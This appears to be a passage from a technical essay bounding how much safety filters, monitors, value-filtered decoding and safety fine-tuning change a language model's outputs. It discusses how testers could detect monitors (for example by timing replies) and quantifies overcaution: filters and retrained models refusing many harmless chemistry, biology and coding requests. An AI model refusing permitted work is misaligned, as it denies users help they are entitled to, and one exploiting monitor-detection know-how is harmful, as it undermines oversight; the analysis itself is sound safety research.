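Blocking bad continuations token by token avoids the repeated draws, but it generally produces a different distribution. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example of a model that assigns equal probability to 17 permitted strings, only one of which, 00000, begins with 0. The conditioned model would write 00000 with probability 1/17. A system that only blocks forbidden tokens starts with 0 or 1 with equal probability, and after a 0 it can only continue with zeros, so it writes 00000 half the time. The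 total variation distance between the two is 1/2 − 1/17 ≈ 0.44, although both write only permitted strings. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) proves that truncating and rescaling is the closest choice at each token, but the example shows that a series of such choices needn't be the closest for a whole response.

The conditioned reference also has a weakness, because someone has to define "safe" and that definition determines which changes count as costless. A developer who classes every answer about chemistry as unsafe could refuse all chemistry questions and still pass. The definition therefore has to come from a written policy that outsiders can inspect, and preferably not from the filter being tested.

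Mₛ is also a poor reference when M almost always complies. If 99.9% of M's responses to a prompt are dangerous, the remaining 0.1% may be misunderstandings or answers that break off early, and Mₛ consists entirely of these. A clear refusal would serve the user better but would be easy to distinguish from Mₛ. At u = 1, M has no safe responses, so Mₛ is undefined. Lee and colleagues had a similar problem when generating training data, because their model gave too few acceptable responses to harmful prompts. They added an instruction to refuse, which produced more acceptable responses but changed their relative probabilities. For prompts like these, a developer should probably specify a preferred refusal and judge it separately.

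### How many harmless prompts a filter must block

Most customers never ask for help making nerve agents, so a developer may care only about the restricted game, in which all prompts come from a stated benign distribution. A filter can do well in this game if it rarely blocks benign prompts. Its ability to do that while still catching harmful ones is limited by how well any algorithm can tell the two apart.

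Suppose a filter blocks a share h of harmful prompts and a share b of benign ones. We can treat the filter itself as a distinguisher that reads a prompt and guesses which of the two distributions it came from. Its advantage at this task is h − b. If no algorithm with the filter's information and computing power has an advantage above A, then h − b ≤ A, and therefore

b ≥ h − A

For example, if A = 0.90, a filter that blocks 99% of harmful prompts must block at least 9% of benign ones. If M would have answered those benign prompts, a tester in the restricted game can answer "modified" whenever it sees a block and gain an advantage of at least 0.09 from one prompt. To reduce b to 1%, the developer would have to let at least 9% of harmful prompts through.

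Anyone who says a filter is costless for ordinary users is therefore also making a claim about harmful prompts. For a filter to block 99% of harmful prompts and only 0.1% of benign ones, A must be at least 0.989.

Research on detecting machine-written text has produced the same inequality. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) presents it as a limit on the share of machine-written texts that a detector can catch, given the share of human texts it wrongly flags and the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) turns the limit into one on AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one:

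AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.90 this is 0.995, so a filter could rank 99.5% of pairs correctly and still have to block 9% of benign prompts to catch 99% of harmful ones.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) measured the trade-off for Jev, a filter that scores how harmful a prompt looks. On 970 prompts, Jev had an average precision of 0.997, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Stricter thresholds still led to more refusals of legitimate requests, and looser ones led to more answers to harmful prompts. The threshold made little difference over a wide range on AdvBench, because Jev gave the harmful prompts there very high scores. It mattered more on XSTest, where Jev scored the unsafe prompts lower.

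The overlap between benign and harmful prompts depends as much on the benign distribution as on the harmful one. If the best possible algorithm with unlimited computing power distinguishes the two distributions with an advantage of 0.90, they overlap by 10%. The overlap may be tiny for a general assistant, because few of the prompts it receives resemble a request for help with a pathogen. It could be large at a virology institute, and the same filter would then have to block far more legitimate work.

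The inequality gives a minimum, and a crude measure can be much worse. Lee and colleagues compared ways of retraining Qwen3-1.7B. One of them, DirectRefusal, teaches the model to refuse without reasoning first. The retrained model gave harmful responses to 5.8% of the prompts in StrongReject, another set of harmful requests, but it also refused 61.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts. With their own method, the figures were 9.6% and 2.0%. DirectRefusal's 3.8-point gain in safety can hardly explain a difference of almost 60 points in needless refusals, so most of those refusals were probably avoidable.

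### Giving the filter more to work with

A developer can loosen the limit by giving the filter more information. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* shows that a detector can separate two similar distributions more easily as it collects more samples from the same source. A filter could likewise judge an account's history instead of a single prompt. Suppose a classifier flags 60% of an attacker's prompts and 10% of an ordinary user's, independently each time. A rule that blocks accounts with at least four flags in ten prompts would catch 94.5% of attackers and 1.3% of ordinary users, which raises the filter's advantage from 0.50 on a single prompt to 0.93. However, an attacker may get several answers before being blocked.

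Attackers can lower A by making harmful requests look ordinary, much as *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* warns that an adversary can use a stronger language model to imitate human writing. A developer who measures A on last year's attacks may therefore overestimate it for next year's.

Filters are also limited by computing power, since developers want them to use much less of it than the models they protect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that if time-lock puzzles exist (puzzles that nobody can solve without a set amount of computation), there are language models for which no prompt filter much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from benign ones. For those prompts A is close to zero, so a fast filter that blocked 99% of them would also block almost 99% of benign prompts. The theorem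 doesn't imply that any commercial model has this property.

Even unlimited computing time would not make every filter perfect. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) studies guardrails that decide whether an AI agent may run a program. A guardrail is sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. For the non-trivial sets of dangerous programs the paper considers, no algorithm is both. A finite blacklist isn't even sound, because there are infinitely many dangerous programs. But this result rules out only perfect guardrails. A guardrail that made one mistake in a billion would be consistent with the theorem and acceptable to most customers, so a developer learns more from an estimate of A.

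### Repairing answers instead of detecting attacks

A defender who can replace a model's answers may not have to decide which prompts are dangerous, as a filter that blocks prompts must. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares the two approaches. A trainer produces a model f and sends it to an attacker, who sends back a batch of inputs meant to make f fail. In defence by detection, the defender only decides whether to flag the batch. In defence by mitigation, the defender may flag it or return answers of its own. All parties run in polynomial time, and the trainer can give the defender information that the attacker never sees.

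A successful defence meets three conditions, where ε is a permitted error rate and δ a permitted probability of failure.

- **Correctness:** with probability at least 1 − δ, f gives invalid answers to at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
- **Completeness:** the defender flags a batch of ordinary inputs with probability at most δ, plus a negligible amount.
- **Soundness:** whatever the attacker does, the probability that more than a share ε of the answers are invalid and the defender raises no flag is at most δ, plus a negligible amount.

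Soundness concerns the answers of f in detection and the defender's own answers in mitigation. Completeness is the condition that protects ordinary users and corresponds to a small b in the filter inequality.

Gluch and Goldwasser prove that for classification, where each input has exactly one right answer, a task has a defence by detection if and only if it has a defence by mitigation. A defender who can detect attacks can mitigate them by returning f's answers together with the flag. Conversely, a defender who can mitigate attacks can detect them by running the mitigation procedure in secret and comparing its answers with f's. The defender flags the batch if the procedure flags it, or if the two sets of answers differ on more than a fraction 4ε of the inputs.

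If ε = 1% and δ = 0.5%, f and the mitigation procedure are each usually wrong on at most 2% of a batch of ordinary inputs. Since each input has only one right answer, they can then differ on at most 4% of the batch. The proof limits false alarms to 8δ, or 4% of batches, ignoring negligible terms. If an attack makes f wrong on more than 7% of the batch but the two sets of answers differ on at most 4%, the mitigation procedure must be wrong on more than 3%. Its soundness makes that unlikely without a flag. The detector therefore works, with somewhat worse error rates than the original defence.

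This comparison fails for generative tasks. Two good poems on the same subject will almost never match, so a detector that treated every mismatch as an attack would flag nearly every output.

Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task for which no detector works. The inputs have levels of difficulty, and a valid answer to an input of level k is itself an input of level at least k + √k, rounded down. A model trained on K samples can answer inputs only up to about level K. The attacker starts with an easy input and feeds each answer back into the model until the model fails, which yields an input that is too hard for it. The attacker then submits an encrypted input of this kind. The encryption is homomorphic, meaning that a model can compute an answer without decrypting the input. Half of ordinary inputs are also encrypted, so the detector can't distinguish the attacker's input from them.

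A mitigating defender draws roughly √K fresh samples (on the order of 100 for K = 10,000), trains a slightly stronger model and uses it to answer every input, without needing to spot the attack. An attacker with far fewer than K samples can't extract anything from f that is too hard for the stronger model. Detection fails even if the detector has vastly more samples and the attacker has only a small, fixed number. The proof assumes that three cryptographic tools exist: identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, short zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can verify, and signatures that nobody can forge.

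The task is artificial, and its failures are invalid answers rather than dangerous ones. But the theorem shows that b ≥ h − A is a limit on blocking, and that a defender can sometimes avoid this limit by treating harmful and benign inputs alike.

The three conditions are also weaker than indistinguishability, because they require valid answers to ordinary inputs but don't require those answers to have the same distribution as f's. A defender could satisfy all three while replacing every poem with an equally valid one in a different style, and a tester in the restricted game would notice at once. Rejection sampling from M with an accurate safety check also meets the stricter standard. On a benign prompt, it nearly always returns M's first response unchanged, and its distance from M is only the share of responses that the check rejects.

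## Monitors and filters

Some safety measures leave the model unchanged and add a program that monitors it. If that program only reads and logs, M′ delivers every response exactly as M wrote it. A tester that sees only text then has an advantage of exactly 0, whatever prompts it sends and however much computing power it has. Even an undetectable watermark gives a weaker guarantee, because a tester with unlimited computing power could find the key.

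### Monitors that only read

Anthropic has used a monitor of roughly this kind since June 2026. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. After each response, the system appends a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. On Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. A filter with that rate would interrupt one harmless conversation in 100. Users don't see the monitor's assessments, so the developer can tolerate many more false alarms than with a filter.

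The advantage stays at 0 only under some conditions. The system has to remove the instruction and the assessment before the user's next message, or they become part of the prompt and may change the next response. If staff read the log and suspend an account, a tester who sends enough suspicious prompts will notice the suspension. If a developer trains the model to assess itself better, the weights change, and ordinary responses may change with them.

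Self-assessment needs little computation. A separate monitor would have to read the whole conversation, but the model has already read it and keeps its intermediate results in memory (the KV cache), so it only has to process the short instruction and write a few tokens. The user doesn't wait for these, because the response is already complete.

Monitoring can make a model less useful even if every response is identical to M's. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5's 30-day data retention is compulsory. A clinic whose rules forbid retention therefore can't use the model at all. Other users may write differently once they know somebody might read their messages. The game doesn't measure this change because it compares responses to the same prompt. If a patient leaves out an embarrassing symptom, M′ answers the incomplete question just as M would, and the advantage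 is still 0. To find this loss, a developer would have to compare what people ask with and without monitoring.

### When the monitor can change the response

Now suppose that the monitor can act. When it fires, the system blocks the response, cuts it short or hands the request to another model. Let f be the probability that the monitor fires on a given prompt. Then

TV(M, M′) ≤ f

To prove this, run M once and let the monitor check the result. If the monitor doesn't fire, M′ delivers M's response, so the two systems give the same text. For any set A of responses, those cases cancel:

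Pr[M′ responds in A] − Pr[M responds in A] = Pr[M′ responds in A and the monitor fires] − Pr[M responds in A and the monitor fires]

Both terms on the right lie between 0 and f, so they differ by at most f. This holds for every set A, so the total variation distance is also at most f.

The distance equals f when the replacement is a message M would never write. It is smaller when the replacement resembles M's own response, for example when M would have refused anyway.

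A flag rate is the average of f over some body of traffic. It therefore limits a tester's advantage from one prompt in the restricted game, as long as the prompts come from the same traffic. With n independent prompts, the two transcripts are identical unless the monitor fires at least once, so

advantage ≤ 1 − (1 − flag rate)ⁿ

The flag rate does not limit the tester's advantage in the full game. A filter with a flag rate of 0.05% might fire every time on one prompt in 2,000 and never on the others. A tester who knows one of the blocked prompts could have an advantage of 1.

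Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 performs like Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback. This is close to an informal version of the bound. With fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions, a tester who sees one ordinary session would have an advantage below 0.05 if nothing else changed the responses. However, the covert limits on AI-development requests changed responses without a fallback, so a complete bound has to add the rate at which those limits applied.

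The inequality also works in reverse, so a difference in scores sets a minimum firing rate. According to the blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic's table shows their scores 5.1 points apart on Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks. Anthropic attributes the gap to its cybersecurity safeguards, although paddo says the affected tasks have nothing to do with cybersecurity. If the scores are exact, the safeguards must have affected at least 5.1% of the attempts.

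A firing rate alone can greatly overstate the loss in performance. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives results for Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, the pass rate on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 was 17.6%, and the combined rate was 22.0%. These rates imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. If Fable 5 would have passed 22.8% of those too, the safeguards lowered the overall pass rate by 0.8 points. The firing rate alone is consistent with a loss of up to 13 points, since Fable 5 might have passed every diverted task.

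### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on the drawbacks of its filters for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system with two language models trained as classifiers. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the response as the model generates it and can stop it at any token. Another model generates the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics.

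Sharma and colleagues measured the 0.38-point rise in refusals by running a version aimed at chemical weapons on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. The rise amounts to 19 extra refusals, and with so few cases the 95% margin is about 0.17 points either way. The classifiers may also have fired more often than the rise suggests, because it leaves out cases where a classifier fired but the model had refused anyway. An earlier prototype, which outside attackers spent thousands of hours testing, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

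The other headline figure, 23.7% more computation, is relative to running the model without classifiers. Sharma and colleagues estimated it from token prices and 1,000 real exchanges, which averaged about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. Both classifiers were versions of the same small model, so reading the input accounted for roughly 97% of the added computation. The 23.7% figure would be lower for people who send short prompts and get long responses, because a classifier only has to read the response that the larger model has to write.

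#### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduce the computation needed for monitoring by reusing the guarded model's internal activations. As the model generates text, a linear probe takes a weighted sum of these activations and turns it into a harm score. They calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running the smaller 4-billion-parameter Gemma. The probe's score determines which exchanges go to a second, larger classifier, and the system blocks a response only if a weighted average of the two scores is too high.

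Cunningham and colleagues tested this system in a shadow deployment, in which a filter runs on real traffic and records what it would have blocked, but blocks nothing. The filter is therefore a passive monitor during the test, and the developer can use its log to estimate how often it would fire if blocking were turned on. The log also contains M's response to every flagged prompt, so the developer can check what users would have lost. However, the developer can't use it to see how users would react to a refusal, for example by rewording the question or cancelling a subscription.

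From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%. About 109 of every 110 exchanges that the probe passed on would therefore have reached the user unchanged, though perhaps with a delay. If the probe's own delay is too short to measure, a tester who times the replies could gain an advantage of up to 0.055 from one exchange in telling the system apart from the unmodified model, compared with 0.0005 for a tester who only reads them.

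The table compares this system with its predecessors. An exchange classifier reads the response together with the prompt, and the two-stage cascade puts a classifier that uses less compute in front of the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues set the older system's computing overhead to 100.

| System | Computing overhead (older system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
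| Older system | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last overhead figure is 3.5% of the older filter's overhead, not 3.5% of the compute needed to run the model. If the older filter's overhead was still about 23.7%, the new overhead is about 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to a model that needs less compute. The 40-fold reduction in the paper's abstract is relative to the exchange classifier, which used 50% more compute than the older system.

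The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In the table, the older design's refusal rate is only 0.073%, so the drop is about a third, and two of the systems that use more compute refuse less often than the final one. The older design probably refuses less in the table than it did in 2025 because Cunningham and colleagues set its threshold to refuse only 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Much of the improvement since 2025 may therefore come from a more lenient threshold.

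#### Who gets flagged

At a flag rate of 0.05%, the chance of at least one flag in 1,000 independent conversations is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. This is also the largest advantage a tester could gain from 1,000 conversations drawn at random from the same traffic. Cunningham and colleagues counted flags on all production traffic, which presumably includes some people who really were asking about weapons. False interventions therefore make up at most 0.05% of the traffic.

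A typical user's chance may be much lower than 39%, because one person's conversations resemble each other. Suppose everyone has the same number of conversations and all the flags fall on 1% of users, who work in sensitive fields. The other 99% then never see a flag, while the users in sensitive fields have a flag rate of 5% and a 64% chance of at least one flag in only 20 conversations.

The 2025 classifiers affected chemists more than other users. Sharma and colleagues selected 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. The model refused 3.6% of these, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase in refusals on general traffic. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, an exam benchmark, and 26.05% of the harder chemistry questions in GPQA. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of protection,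 so some of the mistakes come from limiting how much compute the classifiers use.

#### Wider margins on Fable 5

The low rates of early 2026 don't apply to Anthropic's newer models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic sets its classifiers to flag some requests it knows are probably harmless, and that it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A classifier added in summer 2026 also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

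At launch, the margin covered nearly all of biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August the company retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% overall in its tests. Most of the benefit goes to students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable Opus 5, so a virologist may have gained almost nothing from the retraining. Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

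For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic again chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity. The system card, the safety document published with the model, says the safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

### Filtering one token at a time

A classifier that stops a response halfway leaves the user with a fragment. Value-filtered decoding, the method that Einbinder and colleagues propose, instead rejects single tokens and lets the model carry on. It uses a value function, which gives the probability that M's finished response will be safe if M continues from the text so far:

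V(prompt, y₁ … yₜ) = Pr[M's finished response is safe | prompt, y₁ … yₜ]

The system draws a token from M and keeps it if the value after that token is at least a threshold c. Otherwise it draws another. In the experiments it tried up to 40 candidates and, if none reached c, took the one with the highest value.

M′ therefore generates the same text as M until the first rejection. In one example, a user asks for tips for an aspiring jewel thief. Both responses begin with a statement that the system doesn't endorse illegal activities but can provide "some". M continues with advice on heists, supposedly for storytelling, while M′ continues with tips on jewellery appraisal.

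#### A limit on false interventions

A false intervention here means that the filter rejects a token in a response that would have ended safely. Suppose M responds safely to a prompt with probability p. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, among the responses that would have been safe, the share the filter disturbs is at most

c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

With a threshold of 0.1 and a prompt that M answers safely 99% of the time, the bound is 0.111 × 0.0101, or about 0.11%. If M answers safely only half the time, the bound rises to 11%.

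The proof follows the odds that a response will end badly, divided by the same odds at the start:

Sₜ = (1 − Vₜ)/Vₜ × p/(1 − p)

This ratio starts at 1. By Bayes' rule, Sₜ is also the probability of the first t tokens among unsafe responses divided by their probability among safe ones. If we average the next value of S over safe responses, the denominator cancels and the average equals the current value. S is therefore a martingale, like a gambler's money in a fair game. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 coin and can't go into debt has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k coins. In the example, the value falls below 0.1 only if S exceeds 9 × 99 = 891, so the chance is at most 1/891, again 0.11%.

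A simple count also limits how often the filter intervenes on any response, safe or not. Let q be the probability that the value of M's response ever falls below c. When it first does, the response has a chance of at least 1 − c of ending unsafely. Only a share 1 − p of all responses end unsafely, so (1 − c) × q ≤ 1 − p, and therefore

TV(M, M′) ≤ q ≤ (1 − p)/(1 − c)

In the example this is 0.01/0.9, or about 1.11%. If the values are exact and p is at least c, the filter never completes an unsafe response, because such a response ends with a value of 0 and an acceptable token is always available instead. Any always-safe system must be at least 1% away from M on this prompt, so an exact value filter is almost as close as possible.

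#### Calibration when the values are estimates

Nobody knows the exact values, so Einbinder and colleagues train a small network to estimate them from the model's internal activations. The martingale proof no longer applies, and they replace it with a calibration step.

1. Collect n safe responses from M to prompts like those the system will face.
2. For each response, record the lowest estimated value at any token. The filter would have disturbed the response only if this number is below the threshold.
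3. Choose a permitted rate α, and set the highest threshold that would have disturbed at most ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ − 1 of the n responses, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

With 860 safe calibration responses and α = 5%, the threshold must be set so that the filter disturbs at most 42 of them. The filter will then disturb a new safe response with probability at most α, however poor the estimates are. Poor estimates force a lower threshold, which reduces safety but doesn't break the guarantee. However, the guarantee holds only on average, and only if new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. If a developer calibrates on general traffic, the guarantee doesn't limit how often the filter disturbs safe responses to virologists in particular.

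#### What the filter changed in practice

Einbinder and colleagues tested the method with three small open models on prompts that often draw unsafe responses. The table gives their results for HH-RLHF, one of the three prompt collections. M's responses to the HH-RLHF prompts were safe 84% of the time. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness, counting compliance with harmful requests as helpful.

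| Permitted false interventions (α) | Responses unchanged | Safe responses | Helpful responses | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.2% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 68.9 |
| 25% | 63.6% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 65.4 |
| 45% | 44.2% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 61.7 |
| 65% | 31.4% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 57.4 |
| 85% | 12.8% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 44.7 |

The actual rate of false interventions closely followed α, so the calibration worked. But at the least strict setting, the filter changed 16.8% of responses without a measurable gain in safety. Raising the safe share from 84% to 93.5% meant changing more than half of all responses, although only 16% had been unsafe. With exact values, changing little more than those 16% would have been enough, so most of these changes came from errors in the estimated values. Some interventions made a response worse. In one example, M declined to help with a petrol bomb, but the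 filtered version began to describe one.

The safety figures have standard errors of up to 2.7 points, and the judge disagreed with the researchers on 24 of 280 test cases, so small differences between rows mean little. The prompts are also far more provocative than ordinary traffic, where a filter would probably intervene less often.

Einbinder and colleagues compare their method with three others that favour tokens with higher values at every step, and report that those three changed every response. Their distributions could still be close to M's, because a method that uses its random numbers differently can produce different text with the same odds. The share of unchanged responses does give an upper limit on the distance, by the same argument as a flag rate. At the gentlest setting in the table, the average distance on these prompts is at most about 0.17, but a share of zero doesn't rule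 out any distance.

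## Fine-tuning and other changes to the weights

A developer can put an upper limit on how far M′ is from M by counting how often a filter fires, but fine-tuning has no comparable event to count. The model computes every response from the same weights, so an update meant to stop it from explaining nerve agents can also change which words it is likely to use in a recipe or a love poem. A single response rarely reveals the change, because M could usually have written the same response.

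Researchers have found small components linked to refusal in some model families, but Ulurmak and Kurban caution that these findings don't show that safety as a whole is merely an appended filter. If safety training only added a filter inside the model, the developer could look for it and count how often it fired.

### Training with a penalty for drift

In theory, one common kind of safety training leaves many harmless prompts alone. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a grader gives each response y a reward r(y), and training makes high-reward responses more likely. Reward alone can collapse the model onto a few high-scoring responses. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the usual remedy, a penalty for moving away from the original model:

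maximise (average reward under M′) − β × KL(M′ ‖ M)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If training could choose any distribution it liked for each prompt, the best choice would be

M\*(y) = M(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets this as Bayesian inference, with M as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence.

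To see why M\* is best, use its formula to replace M in the objective, which then simplifies to

β ln Z − β × KL(M′ ‖ M\*)

Training can't change Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when M′ equals M\*.

If all possible responses to a prompt earn the same reward, the factor exp(r(y)/β) is the same for each and cancels against Z, so M\* equals M exactly on that prompt. A safety grader that gives full marks to every answer to algebra questions would therefore not change how the model answers them.

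On a dangerous prompt, the formula moves M towards the conditioned model Mₛ. In the earlier example, M gives dangerous instructions 20% of the time, a warning 50% and a refusal 30%. With a reward of 1 for safe responses, 0 for unsafe ones and β = 0.2, the formula multiplies the probability of each safe response by e⁵ ≈ 148 before normalising. Dangerous instructions fall to 0.17%, while the warning rises to 62.4% and the refusal to 37.4%. As β shrinks, these probabilities approach the 0%, 62.5% and 37.5% of Mₛ.

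A small β also magnifies small differences in reward. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a coefficient of 0.001 for most of its models, with component rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose 10% of M's answers to an algebra question open with a disclaimer and the grader scores those answers 0.01 higher. At β = 0.001, the odds of a disclaimer grow by a factor of e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, and M\* opens with one 99.96% of the time. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a weak penalty similarly puts nearly all the probability on the best-rewarded problem-solving strategy. The *SAVeR²* models may not shift this much, because their training rescales the rewards and stops long before it reaches an optimum.

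We can calculate how equal the rewards have to be. If the rewards for one prompt differ by at most δ, the worst case is a grader that gives one group of responses δ more than the rest. A group that starts with probability p ends with pk/(pk + 1 − p), where k = exp(δ/β). The largest possible gap between the two probabilities gives

TV(M, M\*) ≤ tanh(δ / 4β)

To keep the distance below 0.05, the rewards must agree to within about a fifth of β, or 0.0002 when β is 0.001, and few graders are that consistent.

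### Why real training changes harmless prompts too

The formula assumes that training can set the distribution for each prompt separately, but all prompts share the same weights. Suppose a single weight adds to the log-odds of refusal on every prompt. Raising it by 3 multiplies the odds of refusal by e³ ≈ 20. Refusals of a bomb request rise from 50% to 95%, but refusals of "how do I kill a Python process?" also rise, from 2% to 29%. For a question that M refuses 0.1% of the time, the rate rises to about 2%. Real models have billions of weights and can separate these prompts much better, but training has to find weights that do so.

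The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective that developers use in practice, which averages the reward and the penalty over a set of training prompts. A prompt outside that set therefore adds no penalty, however much the model's responses to it change. Programs often estimate the penalty from the tokens that the model happens to sample. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example responses, usually has no penalty.

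Some methods are designed to limit the change to a few tokens. For harmful prompts, *SafeSteer* (2026) computes the training loss over only a small set of safety-related tokens, and concludes that this "fundamentally eliminates the alignment tax". But the model uses the same updated weights to produce every other token, so training could still change those too.

*Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) addresses the problem more directly by penalizing the KL divergence between the trained model and the original on harmless prompts, averaged over the tokens of each example response. This is close to what a developer would need to limit for the restricted game. However, the average doesn't show how much difference accumulates over a long response.

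In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a frozen copy of the model as a teacher. The teacher gets an extra instruction that encourages refusal on harmful prompts and helpfulness on harmless ones. The student learns to match the teacher without seeing the instruction. Even perfect training would not reproduce M, because the target on harmless prompts is M with a helpfulness instruction.

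### From divergence to advantage

A developer who has both models can measure their divergence even though there are no interventions to count. Pinsker's inequality turns this measurement into a limit on the advantage of a tester who sees one response:

advantage ≤ TV(M, M′) ≤ √(KL / 2)

Divergence adds up across tokens, so an average of 0.001 nats per token comes to 0.5 nats over a 500-token response. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is then at most √(0.5/2) = 0.5.

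This is only an upper bound. If many small, independent differences make up the 0.5 nats, the true distance is about 0.38. The divergence would also be about 0.5 nats if M′ cut the probability of 1% of M's responses by a factor of e⁵⁰, but the distance would then be only 0.01.

A low average per token can also be falsely reassuring. Suppose M refuses a prompt 1% of the time and M′ refuses it 42% of the time, but they are otherwise identical. The divergence is about 0.5 nats, which over 500 tokens again averages 0.001 per token.

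Safety training tends to concentrate its changes in a few tokens. Fu and colleagues compared a small Qwen3 model with the same model under a safety instruction, using 500 harmful prompts. The divergence peaked within the first ten tokens, where the model starts to comply or refuse, and faded after about the thirtieth. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found similar sparsity after reinforcement learning for mathematics rather than safety. One method left more than 83% of token positions with almost no divergence, and another left more than 98%. This sparsity is encouraging for developers who want narrow changes, but 2% of a 500-token response is ten tokens, which is enough to turn an answer into a refusal.

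Pinsker's inequality is uninformative once the divergence reaches 2 nats, since its bound on total variation distance (TV) is then 1, the largest value TV can take. At 0.001 nats per token, this happens after 2,000 tokens, and reasoning models often write more. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), keeps the bound below 1, but at 2 nats the bound is still 0.93, which is little help.

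A strong claim requires a very small divergence. In an earlier example, a tester with 1,000 prompts had an advantage of at most 0.05. To prove this bound with Pinsker's inequality, the developer needs a total divergence of at most 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats. Over 1,000 responses of 500 tokens each, that averages 0.00000001 nats per token.

The inequality holds with the two models in either order, but the token divergences add up to the divergence of the whole response only when the model named first wrote the text. If the developer measures on answers that humans or a third model wrote, the sum can be too low. An average over ordinary prompts supports conclusions only about the restricted game.

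### Four attempts to reduce the tax

Four studies from 2026 try to make a model safer without losing its other abilities. Two of them correct the direction of each training update. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a loss fastest. In the method called orthogonal gradient projection, Guanglong Sun and colleagues compute gradients on a few hundred examples of helpful and truthful answers. They then remove from each safety update the part that lies along those gradients:

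g̃ = g − Σⱼ ⟨g, uⱼ⟩ uⱼ

Here g is the safety gradient and the uⱼ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the reference gradients. For a small enough step, the average loss on the reference examples hardly changes. Guanglong Sun and colleagues stress that this holds only locally and doesn't guarantee that the model keeps all its abilities.

*SAVeR²* trains reasoning models with reinforcement learning on safety and reasoning tasks together. It corrects a safety update only when the update would reduce the reasoning reward. GPT-4o grades both the model's reasoning and its final answer, for example on whether they are harmless and agree with each other.

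In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) choose which attention heads to train. Attention heads are the parts of a model that select which earlier tokens to draw on. For each head, they measure how strongly the safety and general-ability gradients oppose each other, then switch the head off to see how much accuracy and refusals change. They combine the results into a conflict score and train only the quarter of heads with the lowest scores.

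Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervene much earlier. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and included synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well, which made up about 1% of the training text. The model chose the misaligned action in 45% of test scenarios without these documents and in 9% with them. On scenarios that the documents didn't cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. These figures are for the models before assistant training.

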